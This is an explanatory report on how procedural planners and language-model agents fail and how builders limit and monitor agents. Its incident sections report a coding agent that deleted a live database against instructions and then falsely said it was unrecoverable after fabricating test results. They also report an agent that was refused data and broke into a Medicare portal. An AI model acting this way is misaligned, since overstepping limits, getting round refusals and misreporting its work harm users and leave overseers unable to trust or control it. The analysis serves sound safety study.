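All nine crews noticed that something was wrong. Five saw that pressure in the reactor's cooling system was falling quickly, but that humidity and radiation in the building around the reactor were too low for an ordinary leak. The other four noticed unexpected readings elsewhere. At least six crews consulted system diagrams, and three opened the missing procedure on their own judgement. Seven decided to isolate the leaking part of the heat-removal system. The second leak was harder to find, and only five crews identified its source, one of them after an instructor had told them.

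Some crews also interpreted conditions loosely. At one step, crews had to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". It was falling for six crews, but four of them treated it as stable, apparently because they attributed the fall to cooling they already knew about. This let them move on more quickly. Software that compared two pressure readings would have classified the pressure as falling, and observers would not have considered that a mistake.

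In another scenario, crews restored the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and the instructions then sent them back to an earlier procedure. Some of its steps would have undone the repair. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. The procedure writers had foreseen the problem, but left it to the operators' judgement in a background document.

Judgement did not always help. A warning in one procedure allowed crews to start a safety system manually if conditions "degraded", without defining the word. Most crews didn't realise they had this choice and waited until a more explicit criterion was met. In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10 percent, misidentified the fault and failed to take the right action, though one crew out of nine or eleven is too few for a reliable rate.

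The procedures also protected the plant better than these gaps suggest. Roth and colleagues conclude that crews who had followed them by rote would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe core damage, but only after conditions had become much worse. The procedure writers had aimed for an acceptable result whatever the fault, and accepted a slower response to get it. An organisation can design an agent's library of procedures with the same aim, as long as delay does little harm.

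The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often procedures fail in ordinary emergencies. Roth and colleagues explain why rewriting the procedures would not solve the whole problem. A procedure writer can add missing details about how to find a leak, but would have trouble anticipating every order in which symptoms and steps might occur.

### Why instructions remain incomplete

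Suchman (1983) studied office work and argued that trying to make written procedures complete is "an endless task". Office staff have to find out what a procedure means for the case in front of them, and she regarded this as part of the work. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, extended the argument to machines. What an instruction means depends on the situation in which someone follows it, and a designer can't describe all those situations in advance.

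Her main example was a large photocopier with a computer-based help system for first-time users. The later book *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006) explains that such systems treat expertise as a body of statements about a field together with rules for using them. The photocopier displayed an instruction, registered what the user did and displayed the next one. If the user did the wrong thing but the machine's sensors registered the expected action, the instructions continued, and the effects of the mistake appeared several steps later. The server that Schabert and Peters built has a similar weakness because it relies on the model's own reports.

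Suchman's argument applies less directly to a planner whose actions are program calls. A programmer has already defined what pay_refund does, so the software does not have to interpret it. Her point still holds for the earlier step of turning a customer's message into facts, which even perfectly precise methods do not specify.

### Planning without methods

State-space planners don't use methods, so they avoid the problem of missing ones. They receive only the actions, the current situation and a goal, and search for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *HTN or State Space* (Černý and Gemrot, 2013) compares two such planners, SGPlan 6 and Metric-FF, with JSHOP2, a Java version of SHOP2.

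The first test was a puzzle game in which two agents moved through a grid of rooms. Each had to collect one item of every type and reach an exit. Some rooms contained traps that required a matching tool, and an agent with a weapon could try to kill its rival. Černý and Gemrot ran 810 games on maps of 15 to 70 rooms.

| Puzzle game | Games won by the first planner |
|---|---|
| SGPlan 6 against JSHOP2 | 86% |
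| JSHOP2 against Metric-FF | 87% |
| SGPlan 6 against Metric-FF | 92% |

The hierarchical planner lost clearly to one state-space planner and beat the other, Metric-FF, just as clearly. Metric-FF was too slow for the game and had no plan in 87 percent of its steps even on the smallest maps, against around 30 percent for the other two. A program's speed therefore mattered at least as much as whether it used methods.

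Writing the methods also took far more work than describing the game's actions for the state-space planners, which was straightforward. A direct set of methods for JSHOP2 performed much worse than both other planners. It became competitive only after the researchers added rules of thumb for this game and a separate program to find routes. SGPlan performed best, which they attribute mainly to the puzzle-like and fairly static nature of the game, though JSHOP2's implementation may have contributed. In a puzzle, the best order of steps depends on where the items are, so someone writing methods without having seen the map can give little useful advice about that order.

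The second test was a combat game between two pairs of soldiers who could move, shoot and take cover. The outcome depended on how the game was described to the planner. In some descriptions, the planner chose every move and shot. In others, it only assigned each soldier a role, and simple fixed routines did the rest. Planners that assigned roles won between 69 and 79 percent of their games against planners that chose every move. When both sides used roles, no planner was significantly better than another.

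JSHOP2 needed the roles most. In preliminary trials, it often found no plan within several seconds even with a simplified version of its detailed description, so the researchers left that version out of the final games. With roles, it planned in under 10 milliseconds, while the other planners took slightly over 100, perhaps because each had to start as a separate program. Human knowledge about how to divide up the task therefore helped every planner in combat, whether or not that knowledge was written as methods.

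A shop that gave up its methods would be less predictable, because it would no longer be limited to six plans. A state-space planner might find a way to serve the guest without an order number, but it could also ship a kettle without running match_name, unless the author had made that check a precondition or part of the goal.

### Narrower tasks and human help

The simplest way to reduce brittleness is to give the agent less to do. With the same 99 percent coverage at each step, a procedure of ten steps covers about 90 percent of its runs instead of 60 percent. A shop could let the agent handle only logged-in customers and undamaged parcels. But it would need a reliable way to check which cases qualify, which MYCIN lacked, and people would still have to handle the rest.

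An agent can also hand a case to a person when no method applies, as the refund library does with assign_to_supervisor. This works only for gaps the software detects. If it detected every gap, a procedure with 50 steps and 99 percent coverage at each step would send about 395 of every 1,000 requests to a supervisor.

The supervisor also has to understand more than the procedure. Roth and colleagues conclude from their observations that operators need a good mental model of the plant, knowledge of its goals, and an understanding of why the procedures are structured as they are. They recommend training on difficult simulated cases. Organisations that automate routine work may need such training even more, because their staff would see few ordinary cases to learn from.

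### Workflows extracted from an agent's runs

If procedures take too much work to write and maintain, a model can do some of it. In Compiled AI, a model writes the program from a specification. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) starts instead from what an agent has already done. Malik, who works on network operations at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, describes a system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month.

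Suppose an agent keeps tracing the same alarm to a faulty cable with the same four diagnostic commands. The first time, a language model investigates freely, but a person must approve any change to the network. If the repair works, software turns the successful path in the log into a template. It lists the tool calls in order, identifies the conditions that determined each branch the agent chose, and replaces details such as the device's name with variables. Later incidents of the same type use this template, which can then move through two further stages.

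| Stage | What determines the steps | Reproducibility | Tokens per run | Share of runs after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model, within limits | about 50% | 10,000–50,000 | about 25% |
| Hybrid | Fixed steps, with a model to interpret or classify information | about 90% | 1,000–5,000 | about 30% |
| Fixed workflow | Code without a model | 100% | 0 | about 45% |

To become a hybrid, a template needs at least ten successful runs without a safety violation, and at least 90 percent of its runs must have used the same sequence of actions. It must also pass tests that the software generates from earlier successes, and no person may have overridden it recently. To become a fixed workflow, a hybrid needs at least fifty successful runs in which the model classified the information with at least 99 percent consistency. The new rules must cover every input variation seen so far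 and pass the tests without a model, and then a person reviews the code.

At launch, nearly all incidents went to the agent. Over the next eight months, the number of incidents roughly doubled, but the cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent, so the total cost fell by more than 40 percent. Malik also reports that the system resolves over 90 percent of common types of incident without human help, and that fewer than 5 percent of its repairs are unnecessary.

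These figures come from one author and one company, with no comparison group. Malik notes that they describe the platform as a whole and may not apply to other organisations. Cheaper models or other improvements could account for part of the savings. The paper also doesn't explain how the reproducibility percentages were obtained.

A workflow could meet the minimum of ten and then fifty runs without any example of a rare complication, and its rules would still cover "all observed" variation. If a complication occurs in one incident out of a hundred, the chance that it is absent from sixty independent runs is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. Malik acknowledges that the system can promote a workflow too early, after too few cases, and relies on human review and later demotion to limit the damage.

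When a fixed workflow fails, violates a safety rule or no longer passes its tests, the system automatically demotes it to an earlier stage. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the workflow's code could no longer read it. The system turned the workflow back into a hybrid so that a language model could interpret the new format, whereas in XCON a person would have had to rewrite the rule. After a series of successful runs, the system restored the fixed version.

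The update caused an obvious failure, which made the repair possible. If the update had kept the format but changed a unit, such as from seconds to milliseconds, the code would have read the number without an error and might have acted on a value a thousand times too large. Tests built from old logs would still pass, because those logs contain the old output. Someone would have to detect the problem from its effects on the network.

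Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because people can check fixed code before it runs. Demotion reverses part of that gain just when conditions have changed. An engineer used to one fixed sequence may then face a model's interpretation of unfamiliar data. The engineer therefore needs to know which stage a workflow is in to predict what it will do.

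## How builders of working language-model agents limit their autonomy

Malik describes one platform at one company. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how other organisations build agents, using interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about agents in full or pilot use. The agents worked in 26 fields, most often technology, banking and corporate services, and about half served the organisation's own employees.

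In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely. In the survey, 68 percent of the agents could run at most ten steps before they needed input from a user, and 47 percent could run at most four. Only 60 people answered this question, so 68 percent is about 41 agents.

Even fewer answers support the claim that reliability is the builders' main difficulty. Of 29 respondents who ranked five kinds of challenge, 11 put "core technical performance" first. That category also covers speed, growth in the number of users and limits on computing power, so it is unclear how many of the 11 had reliability in mind. The interviews support the claim better. Several teams said that errors increased as tasks became more complex, and that they relied on experts to check results because they had no adequate test cases.

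Teams also limited what their agents could reach or change:

| Limit | Example | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent that investigates outages writes a report, and engineers make the repair | What to examine and what to recommend |
| A sandbox, or isolated copy of the system | An agent rewrites old code, and software merges the changes only after they pass checks | How to rewrite the code |
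| Simplified functions in front of the real system | The outage agent never sees the details of the live system | Which functions to call |
| The access rights of its user | An office assistant may open only what its user may open | Everything within those rights |

Six teams used read-only access and three used a sandbox. The team that copied its users' access rights found them hard to enforce, because the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

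### An agent that seeks insurance approval

One of the 16 workflows prepares requests to health insurers for clinicians. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each task on its own but can't choose different tasks.

A nurse who knows the workflow can predict that the medical review will follow the coverage lookup, but not what the review will conclude, because no written rule determines how the agent reads a patient's record or which details it considers important. The refund library has explicit conditions for DECIDE, such as the 30-day limit. In the insurance workflow, a model makes the corresponding decision without such conditions, and a mistake there could keep a patient from getting the treatment.

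The team therefore checks results as well as order. A second model scores how confident it is in each response. Experts receive the cases with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Without the random sample, the team would learn of errors in high-scoring responses only from their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in a patient's approval.

Pan and colleagues report that teams limit their agents partly through prompting. Their count of 16 workflows does not distinguish sequences that software enforces from sequences that a model is only asked to follow. This matters because models in the experiments often skipped steps when the procedure was only in their instructions. About one deployed agent in eight had instructions of more than 10,000 tokens. Instructions tend to grow as teams add exceptions and company rules.

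### Do builders prefer control?

The study concludes that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep their agents controllable, and many of the interviewed teams said the same. The full set of survey responses, which includes prototypes and research projects, also contains more agents that run for tens of steps or without any limit. But the researchers did not follow any one agent from prototype to deployment. Teams may have tightened the limits before release, or agents with short tasks may have been easier to release.

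The 68 percent includes some agents that stop because they have finished. The survey asked how many steps an agent can execute "until user input is required", so an agent that looks up an answer in three steps and then waits for the next question belongs in the lowest group, even if its builders never considered a limit. The "user" could also be another program.

Many of the workflows also came from existing business processes. If a clinic's staff already check coverage before medical necessity, its engineers may adopt that sequence simply because it exists. For these reasons, the figures are weaker evidence of the teams' motives than the interviews are, though the teams may still have described those motives correctly.

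Pan and colleagues found participants through their professional networks and at events about agents, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The researchers looked for agents that had reached real users, so teams whose tightly limited agents failed would not appear in the interviews, and they can't show that limits made the other agents succeed. They advise against treating their percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

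The models are also out of date. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and may have set some of their limits because of those models' weaknesses. A better model would remove the need for a limit set only because of errors on complex tasks. It would help much less if a team can't find out whether a result is right. The insurance team would still learn of errors late, however rarely they occurred. If this reasoning is correct, builders should relax their limits first in fields where they can check results quickly.

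### Agents that write software

In programming, automated tests can check new code within minutes. The one team in the study that let its agent explore freely used it to move code to a newer version of Spark, a data-processing system. The agent worked in a sandbox, and its changes had to pass rigorous automated checks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, a coding agent that chooses its own steps, works in each turn. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, around the time the number of users doubled.

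These figures conflict with the survey less than they seem to, because most turns are short and many would probably also count as a few steps before user input. The bigger difference is that nobody prescribes the order of those steps. Limiting how long an agent works is a separate choice from limiting what it does next, and Claude Code's users mostly limit how long it works.

The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate measures how hard a task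 is for people, not how long an agent can safely run. Anthropic sells the agent, so its conclusion needs independent confirmation.

Newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets these differences as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in. Experience may not explain the differences, though, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

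The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It has no written rule for when to ask. These stops come from the same learned policy as its other actions, so a supervisor can't rely on the agent to stop before a particular mistake.

In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, software engineering accounted for almost half, and no other field exceeded a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks but 67 percent for complex ones, where step-by-step approval takes more work. Claude classified the calls and could not see reviews that took place later in a customer's own systems.

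### From approval to automatic checks

Claude Code originally followed a written rule by default, which was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, so anyone could predict when it would stop. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of the requests and, over time, stopped paying close attention to them. Although most of the requests may well have deserved approval, the figure is a reason to treat the survey with caution, because an agent that stops after ten steps is under control only if the person then looks at what it has done.

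On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier now checks the agent's tool calls instead of the user being asked to approve them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. In the company's internal tests, the classifier also caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through the requests by hand. The change may therefore have made the agent safer but its stops harder to predict, since a learned classifier has replaced a rule that anyone could state.

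Anthropic uses automatic screening on a much larger scale for its own research. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month, too many for any team of people to make one at a time, and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. The block rate alone does not show how many harmful actions got through or how many harmless ones the software stopped.

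### Anthropic's advice, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents and advises developers to use the simplest design that does the job, which may be a single call to a model. It recommends workflows for tasks that can be divided into fixed parts, and developers can put a software check between any two steps. It recommends agents only for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps and the developer has some trust in the model's decisions. Developers can also set a maximum number of steps as a safeguard.

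The post names customer support as a good use for agents, alongside coding, because software can handle refunds and the company can measure how many requests the agent resolves. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were more cautious, and gave their agents for outside customers particularly tight workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical steps.

In a guest column for SiliconANGLE, *Why AI agents might not be right for you* (2026), Jason Bloomberg recommends ordinary software wherever there is one right answer, as in payroll, and no agents at all for anyone unwilling to accept an occasional bad decision. The first rule is hard to apply to a whole job. In the insurance workflow, looking up coverage has a right answer, but judging medical necessity may not.

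Newer products make the line between workflows and agents less clear. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that Claude Code can write a reusable script that directs many subordinate agents at once. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes such scripts as custom-built for the task at hand. A person can read the script like any written procedure, but a model wrote it, perhaps minutes earlier, and the subordinate agents still make their own decisions within it. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* advises users to try the feature on a limited task first, mainly because it can use far more tokens than an ordinary session. A setting also lets Claude decide when a task needs such a script, so the user may not know beforehand whether Claude will write one.

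By autumn 2026, Anthropic mostly limited what its agents could access and which kinds of action they could take. Claude Duet, an assistant that works in people's accounts while they are away, must ask before it makes a payment, deletes information or sends a potentially sensitive message. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that some actions, such as trading securities, are forbidden even if the user approves. Within these limits, Duet may do its work in any order.

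Anthropic argues that companies can't rely on a person to check each step of an agent that runs unattended, so the system itself must contain the limits. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs failed software builds. Its owner might allow it to contact only the server that stores the code and the one that supplies software packages. Passwords and access keys stay outside the agent's workspace, and a log records every tool call and its result.

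Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) covers agents that decide when to act as well as how. They sleep until a timer or an event, such as a message from another program, wakes them. Anthropic attributes renewed interest in such agents largely to newer models, which it describes as better at understanding what users want and knowing when to check in with them. Newer models are also cheaper to run on long tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 costing 78 percent less per solved task than Claude Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark. These improvements support the view that some of the limits on agents in 2025 were a response to the models of the time, although the evidence again comes from the company that sells the models.

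A shop could apply these limits to its refund agent by letting it contact only the order system and the payment service, and by requiring approval for every payment. The shop would then know which systems the agent can reach, and a clerk would see each refund before it was paid, but neither limit would make the agent check the customer's name first.

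## Failure reports: errors that stop the agent and errors that go unnoticed

Suppose a customer requesting a refund mistypes one digit of the order number, and the shop's language-model agent skips the name check and looks up a stranger's order. The clerk who must approve the refund sees a real order, delivered twelve days ago and priced below the limit, and approves it. The stranger gets the money, and the shop learns of the mistake only if somebody complains. An agent that stopped with an error message would have done less harm, even if it stopped far more often.

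### Where error signals come from

A planner has to check preconditions to plan, so it needs no extra checks to report that it has no usable method or action left. An agent that rechecks the preconditions just before each action can also catch later changes, such as another customer buying the last kettle.

The meaning of a "no plan" message depends on how the search ended. If the planner tried every option in a small library, the library has no way to serve this customer. If it ran out of time, the computer may only have been busy. A supervisor needs to know which happened to decide whether to edit the library or try again. Some failures produce no message at all. When Remote Agent deadlocked, its software kept running, and the team noticed only because the engine was still on.

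These checks can't detect a misread message or a mistyped 300-day limit, because the planner then produces a valid plan from a false fact or a wrong rule.

Backtracking can even hide a fault that the planner has detected. In the kettle example, pay_refund failed because the card had expired, and the planner moved on to the exchange. If a faulty update made the payment software report every card as expired, customers who would accept a replacement would get new kettles instead of refunds, and each of those requests would end with a valid plan. The other customers would go to a supervisor, whose growing queue might be the first sign of the fault. To find the cause quickly, the shop would need a log that also records the options the planner rejected.

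The last rule in a procedure also affects whether anyone notices a gap in the others. DECIDE ends with assign_to_supervisor, so a customer who fits no other rule reaches a person. If it ended with an unconditional refund instead, those customers would get money, and nobody would hear about the gap.

A learned policy has no equivalent of "no method applies". It always has a next action, even in a situation unlike anything in its training, because its action probabilities always add up to 1. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin without any sign of trouble. A language-model agent can ask for help, and its tools can return errors. But whether it asks depends on the same policy that may be making the mistake, and newer models have not consistently become better at telling their successes from their failures.

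### Counting the failures nobody sees

If an agent fails in a share f of its runs and signals a share d of those failures, the share of runs with an unnoticed failure is

u = f × (1 − d)

The table applies this to two agents that each handle 10,000 requests. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real planner or language model.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 10% | 2% |
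| Share of failures signalled | 95% | 20% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 200 |
| Signalled failures | 950 | 40 |
| Unnoticed failures | 50 (0.5% of runs) | 160 (1.6% of runs) |

Agent A fails five times as often as Agent B but has less than a third as many unnoticed failures. Agent B would have to signal 75 percent of its failures to have as few unnoticed failures as Agent A.

Which agent is cheaper depends on what each kind of failure costs. Suppose a clerk needs $5 worth of time to deal with a signalled failure. If an unnoticed failure costs the shop $60, Agent A's failures cost $7,750 in total and Agent B's cost $9,800. If an unnoticed failure costs only $30, the totals are $6,250 for Agent A and $5,000 for Agent B. Agent A is cheaper when an unnoticed failure costs more than about 8.3 times as much as a signalled one. A mistaken payment to a stranger is likely to cost that much, but a clumsy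 sentence in a letter is not.

The calculation also assumes that the clerks act on every signal. If they overlook one in five, another 190 of Agent A's failures go unnoticed, for a total of 240, while Agent B's total rises only from 160 to 168. Agent A keeps its advantage only if the clerks act on at least 88 percent of the signals, which is harder with Agent A's 950 signals than with Agent B's 40.

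### A signalled error that destroyed a rocket

An error that is reported immediately can still cause harm if the response to it is wrong. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to an error that the rocket's software detected and reported as its specification required.

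Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one backup. Part of their software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On the older Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, but it had no purpose on Ariane 5. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large to convert.

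Engineers had foreseen this type of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing time, because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The specification for the units didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested them on it.

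For every such error, the specification required the unit to signal the failure to the rest of the rocket, store the details in memory and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic information, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

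Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the backup can take over, but it doesn't help with a design error that both units share. The Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best available data. The failed calculation had no use in flight, so the units could probably have ignored the error without harm.

Continuing after an error is also risky. If a sensor sends a poor estimate that nothing marks as poor, an error that would have stopped the unit goes unnoticed instead. A unit in flight therefore needs to keep sending data but flag it as doubtful in a form the receiving computer can recognise. A refund agent can usually stop, because a customer can wait a day for an answer.

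The error record did help the investigators. They recovered both units near the launch pad, read the stored details and reproduced the failure in simulations. The Inquiry Board published its explanation 45 days after the flight.

### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using in 2003. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

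Knight's software split each customer order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. The old function had counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the function and reused the flag that had once switched the function on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, the flag started the old function, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete.

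The software made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The code on every server was deterministic, and engineers could have read it. A proof that the new code never trades more than the customer ordered would have covered only seven of the eight servers, because the eighth was not running the new code.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

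People therefore noticed the symptom almost at once but could not find its cause. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the error while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, which then began handling more orders there.

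According to the SEC, a second check of the installation could have prevented the losses. The SEC also faults Knight for not comparing the orders that left this part of the software with those that entered it. Nobody would have needed to understand the old function to make that comparison. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

### A formula that was wrong for years

Knight's software ran out of control too fast for its staff to correct it. The Australian government had several years to correct Robodebt, a scheme that calculated debts for welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

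Averaging spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report for the public inquiry, explains that this assumes stable earnings. Many recipients' earnings weren't stable, especially those of students and people without standard full-time hours.

An invented example shows how a debt could arise from nothing. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $200 in that fortnight. A student has no income for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. She then works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She has received exactly what the rules allow. Her yearly income is $26,000, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be

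500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $100

The formula therefore finds an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, and she gets a bill for $5,200.

Software that runs this formula has no error to report because each step of the arithmetic is correct, so the warnings came from people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But the government kept it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer base debts solely on averaged income. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging during those years.

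Complaints are also an unreliable way to detect errors. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that some recipients could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. If a scheme treats silence as agreement, its errors are most likely to go unnoticed when they affect the people who find it hardest to object.

Estimates of the number of people affected vary. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, says the government raised about $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from a later government of a rival party, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

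The written formula did make the error easier to correct once the government accepted that there was one. In 2020, it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. If a learned policy had estimated each debt from many details of a person's record, officials would have found it much harder to tell which debts were wrong.

### A deleted database and what the agent said about it

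In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told the agent not to make further changes without his permission. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

Lemkin reported that when he questioned the agent, it confirmed the deletion and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

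Lemkin's order to stop making changes was only advisory. The agent's explanation was text that a model generated after the event, so "panicked" is not evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent's admission happened to be true and its statement about recovery was false, but Lemkin could learn this only by checking the database and trying the restore function.

A missing database is hard to overlook, but Lemkin also reported that the agent had earlier produced made-up data and false test results, which hid faults in the application. Such fabrications are more dangerous in one respect, because a user who trusts them has no reason to look further.

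Other models have been less forthcoming than Replit's agent was about the deletion. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports findings by the UK's AI Security Institute that models that broke a test's rules rarely admitted it when questioned.

### Twelve weeks until the first report

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the agent asked for certain data and was refused. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and copied non-public statistics and internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

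Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the following dates from documents that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
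| 11 September | Staff at the responsible agency, Services Australia, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public |

Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another four before it told the agency. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. The government had not itself detected the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why it had not.

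The refusal was clear, but the agent continued by another route. A planner could have tried only the other methods in its library before returning failure. A learned agent's tendency to look for another way also makes it useful to a customer without an order number, and its designers can't easily preserve that flexibility while preventing it from working around refusals through training alone.

From the start, OpenAI had records that made its agent's actions at least partly auditable, but nobody audited them for weeks. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of past test and training runs, according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) explains that the search followed a more conspicuous incident in July, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a US technology company. Without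 that incident, OpenAI might have taken longer to look.

There were earlier warnings about OpenAI's agents, as there were about Knight's system in its unread emails. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites a technical report in which OpenAI concedes that it missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them.

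Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Infobae, he said the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but it is the company's own account of a single case, and the 48 hours may have been counted from the alarm rather than from the access.

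### Why incident reports cannot give failure rates

These cases show how failures can happen, but not how often they do. To calculate a rate, an investigator would need to count the comparable runs and all the failures among them. Inquiries usually begin with one failure too large to ignore. In the Medicare case, even the billions of runs OpenAI searched are not a suitable total, because many may have given the agent no opportunity to access an outside system.

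The count of failures is just as uncertain. A silent failure gets into the record only if someone later discovers and reports it. According to Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide whether to report breaches by their agents. Public reports can also leave out much of the evidence. Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such incidents, says in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that the government published the 18 recommendations of its review but not the findings.

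Records based on error signals can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Someone who counted only signalled failures would find 950 for Agent A and 40 for Agent B, and conclude that Agent B was about 24 times as reliable. Agent B actually fails a fifth as often as Agent A, and it has more than three times as many unnoticed failures.

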